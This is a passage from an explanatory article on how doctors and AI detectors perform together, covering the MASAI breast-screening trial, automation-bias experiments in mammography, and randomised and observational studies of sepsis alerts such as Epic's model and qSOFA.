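Because people and networks tend to miss different cases, the two together could miss fewer than either does alone. That depends on how people respond to the detector. A doctor may dismiss a correct alarm, or look less carefully at a patient because there was no alarm. The alarm may also come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. Epic's first model alerted doctors there a median of 0 minutes before sepsis began, so at least half of those alerts gave no advance warning.

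An accurate detector may also fail to make its users much more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with the help of the language model GPT-4 and some without. The doctors scored 74% without the model and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and nobody tested why its users gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

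To measure the benefit directly, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors had the detector with patients whose doctors did not. If hospitals choose whether to use it, the two groups may differ in other ways, since a hospital that buys a sepsis alert may also be hiring more nurses. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the use of the detector or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

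### The MASAI trial of breast screening

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, took place in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram and the second sees the first one's verdict. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the set-up in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the woman to standard reading or reading with AI. The radiologists knew which group she was in, but she and the radiographer did not.

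In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without marks and then with the program's marks on suspicious spots. They had instructions to call back the 1% of women with the highest risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

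An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how strongly the program concentrated the cancers:

| Score in the AI group | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The program gave no score to another 306 women, whose mammograms were read in the standard way. The table does not measure the program's own sensitivity, because it leaves out any cancer that the program scored low and the radiologist also missed.

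Lång and colleagues deliberately used the scores to influence the radiologists, whom they expected to overlook fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. The same effect makes people miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe, who studied that effect in volunteers, calculated in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the mammograms raises the share among the rest only to 0.8%. The selection in MASAI was much sharper, since one in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer. But a radiologist reading the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 found only one cancer in about 5,000, and people miss the most when targets are that rare.

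In the interim analysis, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345) than in the group without AI (83,231). They made about 190 readings for each cancer found with AI and 410 for each found without it. The researchers did not measure the time saved.

### Cancers that surfaced between screenings

The closest measure of how many cancers a screening programme misses is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. A higher detection rate does not prove that a programme misses fewer cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) excluded 19 of the 105,934 women, followed the rest, and reported their interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

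| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the result only just excludes a larger increase. The trial provides good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women without many more misses. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that it does. If the two ways of reading were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large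 about four times in ten.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both groups, the extra detections alone would have produced about two thirds of the improvement.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening than those without it, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards in the AI group. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers found one screening round early, and others may never have harmed the woman. In the interim analysis, the AI group had more invasive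 cancers (184 against 165) and more in situ cancers (60 against 38), which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do.

The next screening rounds should help separate these explanations. If AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time. Kristina Lång told The ASCO Post that studies of later rounds are still needed. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

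The trial also can't show how many cancers the program and the radiologists both missed. About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, but some of these tumours were probably not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82 of the 119 women, even in hindsight.

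In other cases the program may have given a high score but the radiologists disagreed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave the highest score to 45% of interval cancers in a Norwegian screening programme. A newer version did no better on these, although it gave the highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found. Cancers that both the program and the radiologists miss can also stay hidden for longer, because a cancer that causes no symptoms before the next screening does not count as an interval cancer.

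All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI program, one type of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers after introducing AI. Those programmes did not assign women at random, but their results make it less likely that the higher detection rate was specific to one Swedish hospital.

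### What radiologists do with wrong advice

MASAI shows the average effect of good but imperfect advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested the effect of wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

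| Experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Beginners did almost as well as experts when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed how much the beginners depended on the advice. Experience reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

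The effect is probably smaller in practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, no patient's care depended on the answers, and some of the wrong suggestions were too high rather than too low, which would lead to false alarms. The experiment also compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. The program had missed the cancer in 14 of them. The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the program. Their eyes paused on slightly fewer places per second with the program, 0.44 instead of 0.47. This small change suggests that they may have looked in much the same way but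 dismissed what they saw more readily.

The readers did not always follow the program. On 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked as suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm alone but only two did with the program, although it had put three marks on the images. Perhaps the readers were less willing to call any mammogram suspicious in the second round. Because they all worked alone first, the experiment can't separate the program's influence from other changes between the rounds.

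*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* supports the idea of a shift in threshold. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI advice, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so its advice was probably too reassuring for this set.

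These results are compatible with MASAI because both experiments contained far more machine errors, or far more cancers, than a clinic does. Suppose a program misses 10% of cancers and lowers its users' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. That alone lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. The program makes up for this if it raises its users' sensitivity on the other 90% by at least 3.6 points.

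People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Training may not be enough to prevent the problem. In another trial, a language model's wrong suggestions misled doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the researchers could not tell whether the course had helped.

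### Whether sepsis alerts change treatment

Finding the cancer is most of the task in breast screening, but a sepsis alert helps only if someone then treats the patient sooner than they would have anyway. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two small randomised trials in which treatment was faster with an alert. In a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The other trial combined an alert in the patient record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. This shortened the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, though the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the alert.

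Machine learning alerts for septic shock made no visible difference in four children's emergency departments. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports that 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis got antibiotics and fluids within an hour when doctors could see the alerts, and 38.9% when they could not. The alerts did not reduce the number who went into shock either. Staff still said the system felt valuable, and the departments were using it six months later, which shows why user satisfaction is weak evidence that an alert works. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

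Faster care may not reduce deaths. In the trial *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, paging doctors about patients at risk of incomplete treatment raised the share who received all the recommended care from 17.1% to 22.7%. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

### A simple rule and Epic's model

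The largest randomised trial among these, SCREEN, tested qSOFA, a rule that involves no machine learning. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran the trial on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia from 2019 to 2021. qSOFA raises an alert when a patient has at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to the trial's plan, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alerts were silent on all 45 wards at first. The researchers then made them visible on five more wards at a time, in random order.

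Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 patients. In the groups with visible and silent alerts, 3.2% and 3.1% of patients died in hospital within 90 days. Yet after adjustment for the ward and the period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the alert cuts deaths by 15%, but an epidemic makes patients sicker later in the trial, when more wards have visible alerts:

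| Period | Deaths with silent alerts | Deaths with visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 280 of 14,000 (2.0%) | 102 of 6,000 (1.7%) |
| Late | 180 of 6,000 (3.0%) | 357 of 14,000 (2.55%) |
| Both | 460 of 20,000 (2.3%) | 459 of 20,000 (2.3%) |

In SCREEN, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Randomizing the order in which wards got visible alerts protects against choosing the most promising wards first, but it can't keep an epidemic from coinciding with the later steps. The results clearly needed some adjustment, and the whole benefit depends on the statistical model having adjusted them correctly. After adjustment, patients with visible alerts were also more likely to start dialysis and to get a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

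The evidence for Epic's sepsis model is weaker because it comes from a quasi-experiment, in which patients were not randomly assigned. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compares patients at one health system before and after clinicians could see the model's scores. The researchers trained statistical models on 86,884 earlier hospital stays to predict what would have happened in 14,254 later ones without Epic's model. They expected 1.82% of the later patients to die, and 1.21% did. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than expected.

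A fall of one third in all hospital deaths is a large effect to attribute to an alert for one illness. The later period ran only from late August to late December 2024, so it left out most of the winter. The study also includes about 195 stays a day before the model became visible but only about 111 a day afterwards, which suggests that something else about the patients or the records had changed. For example, if the later data left out people who were still in hospital at the end of December, deaths and long stays would both look rarer. Statistical predictions can correct only for recorded differences.

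None of these studies compared Epic's alert and the qSOFA rule on the same patients. In the Thai trial, a different machine learning model separated patients with and without sepsis significantly better than qSOFA. But there is stronger evidence that qSOFA saves lives, because researchers tested it in a large randomised trial. A hospital could compare the two alerts directly by showing Epic's on some randomly chosen wards and qSOFA's on others.

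### How studies without random assignment mislead

An alert can make survival look better just by changing who is diagnosed. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with diagnosed sepsis die. A new alert leads doctors to diagnose 25 more patients with mild illness, all of whom survive. Mortality among patients with diagnosed sepsis falls from 20% to 16%, although the same 20 people die. The SCREEN researchers avoided this problem by counting deaths among all patients on the wards.

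The problem could affect studies that compare sepsis patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert. One such study followed 6,217 sepsis patients in two San Diego emergency departments, where a deep learning model called COMPOSER alerted nurses. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alerts, according to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes*. The model may well have helped, but part of the difference could have come from other improvements in treatment or a higher share of mild cases.

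*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites an analysis of 22 studies in which mortality was 19% lower with sepsis alerts. Combining studies reduces the influence of chance but not of a bias they share, so how much of that difference the alerts caused depends on how the hospitals in each study decided which patients would have them.

Some designs come closer to a randomised trial. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study of a score that warns of worsening illness and prompts a nurse and doctor to meet. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill but triggered no alert. At the threshold, alerts reduced the share of patients who needed more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. The method is convincing if nobody can manipulate the scores,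 but it measures the benefit only for patients near the threshold, so it can't show what happens to the detector's worst misses, the very sick patients with low scores.

### Filter, second reader or adviser

A machine used as a first filter decides which cases people will look at. As a second reader, it judges every case separately from the person, and an alarm from either leads to a further check. As an adviser, it shows its answer before the person decides. The table compares these roles with a person working alone, using 100 hypothetical cancers. Working separately, the person and the machine would both find 70 of them, only the person would find 12, only the machine would find 10, and neither would find 8. When the machine is an adviser, the person is assumed to accept seven of its ten extra finds but overlook half of the 12 it missed.

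| Arrangement | Found by both (70) | Found only by the person (12) | Found only by the machine (10) | Found by neither (8) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Machine as first filter | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Machine as second reader | 70 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Machine as adviser | 70 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 17 |

When a detector is used as a filter, nobody looks at the cases it clears, so nobody catches the ones it misses. Operators can reduce these misses by letting it clear only cases with very low scores, but this leaves people more to read. Screening for diabetic eye disease can go further and do without the specialist's reading altogether. Sánchez describes a trial in which such a system, tested on 900 people, detected 87% of cases. At that rate, 13 of every 100 people with the disease would go home with a normal result that no specialist had checked.

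A person and a detector can each catch cases the other misses, provided that the person does not see the detector's answer first. Using both produces more false alarms to check, and the people who check them may discard real cases. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram with a high AI score went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had judged it normal. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

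The gain is less certain when AI replaces one of two radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this on past mammograms from 50,000 British women, with 22 readers settling disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist. After this step, sensitivity and specificity were no more than 5% worse than with two radiologists. This supports using AI to save radiologists' time, but it does not show that a radiologist and AI together miss fewer cancers than two radiologists.

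When a machine advises a person, the outcome depends on when the person follows its advice. Someone who always copied the machine would miss 20 of the 100 invented cancers, more than when working alone, while someone who always recognised whether they or the machine was right would miss only 8. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated this with Australian data and found that automation bias made results worse where several people read each mammogram but better where only one did. Several readers probably help because they make different errors, and a shared adviser makes their errors more alike. A single reader has no such variety to lose, so following a more accurate machine can help.

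MASAI used its program as both a mild filter and an adviser. Radiologists still read every mammogram, but only one radiologist read each mammogram with a low score, and that radiologist knew the score. Hiding the score until the radiologist had recorded an opinion would make the program's misses easier to catch, but would lose the extra attention that a high score is meant to produce.

People who work with a detector for a long time may also become worse at finding things alone. Some AI systems mark possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, such AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40% to 55%. But in four Polish centres, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without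 AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so the patients may have differed. If the decline is real, a hospital that stops using its detector could miss more adenomas than it did before introducing it.

None of the three arrangements catches the eight cancers that both the person and the machine miss. That number depends on how much their errors overlap (their error consistency), so a slightly less accurate detector that makes different errors can work better alongside a person. For example, a machine that found only 76 of the 100 cancers, including 14 of the 18 that the person missed, would leave four undetected instead of eight when used as a second reader.
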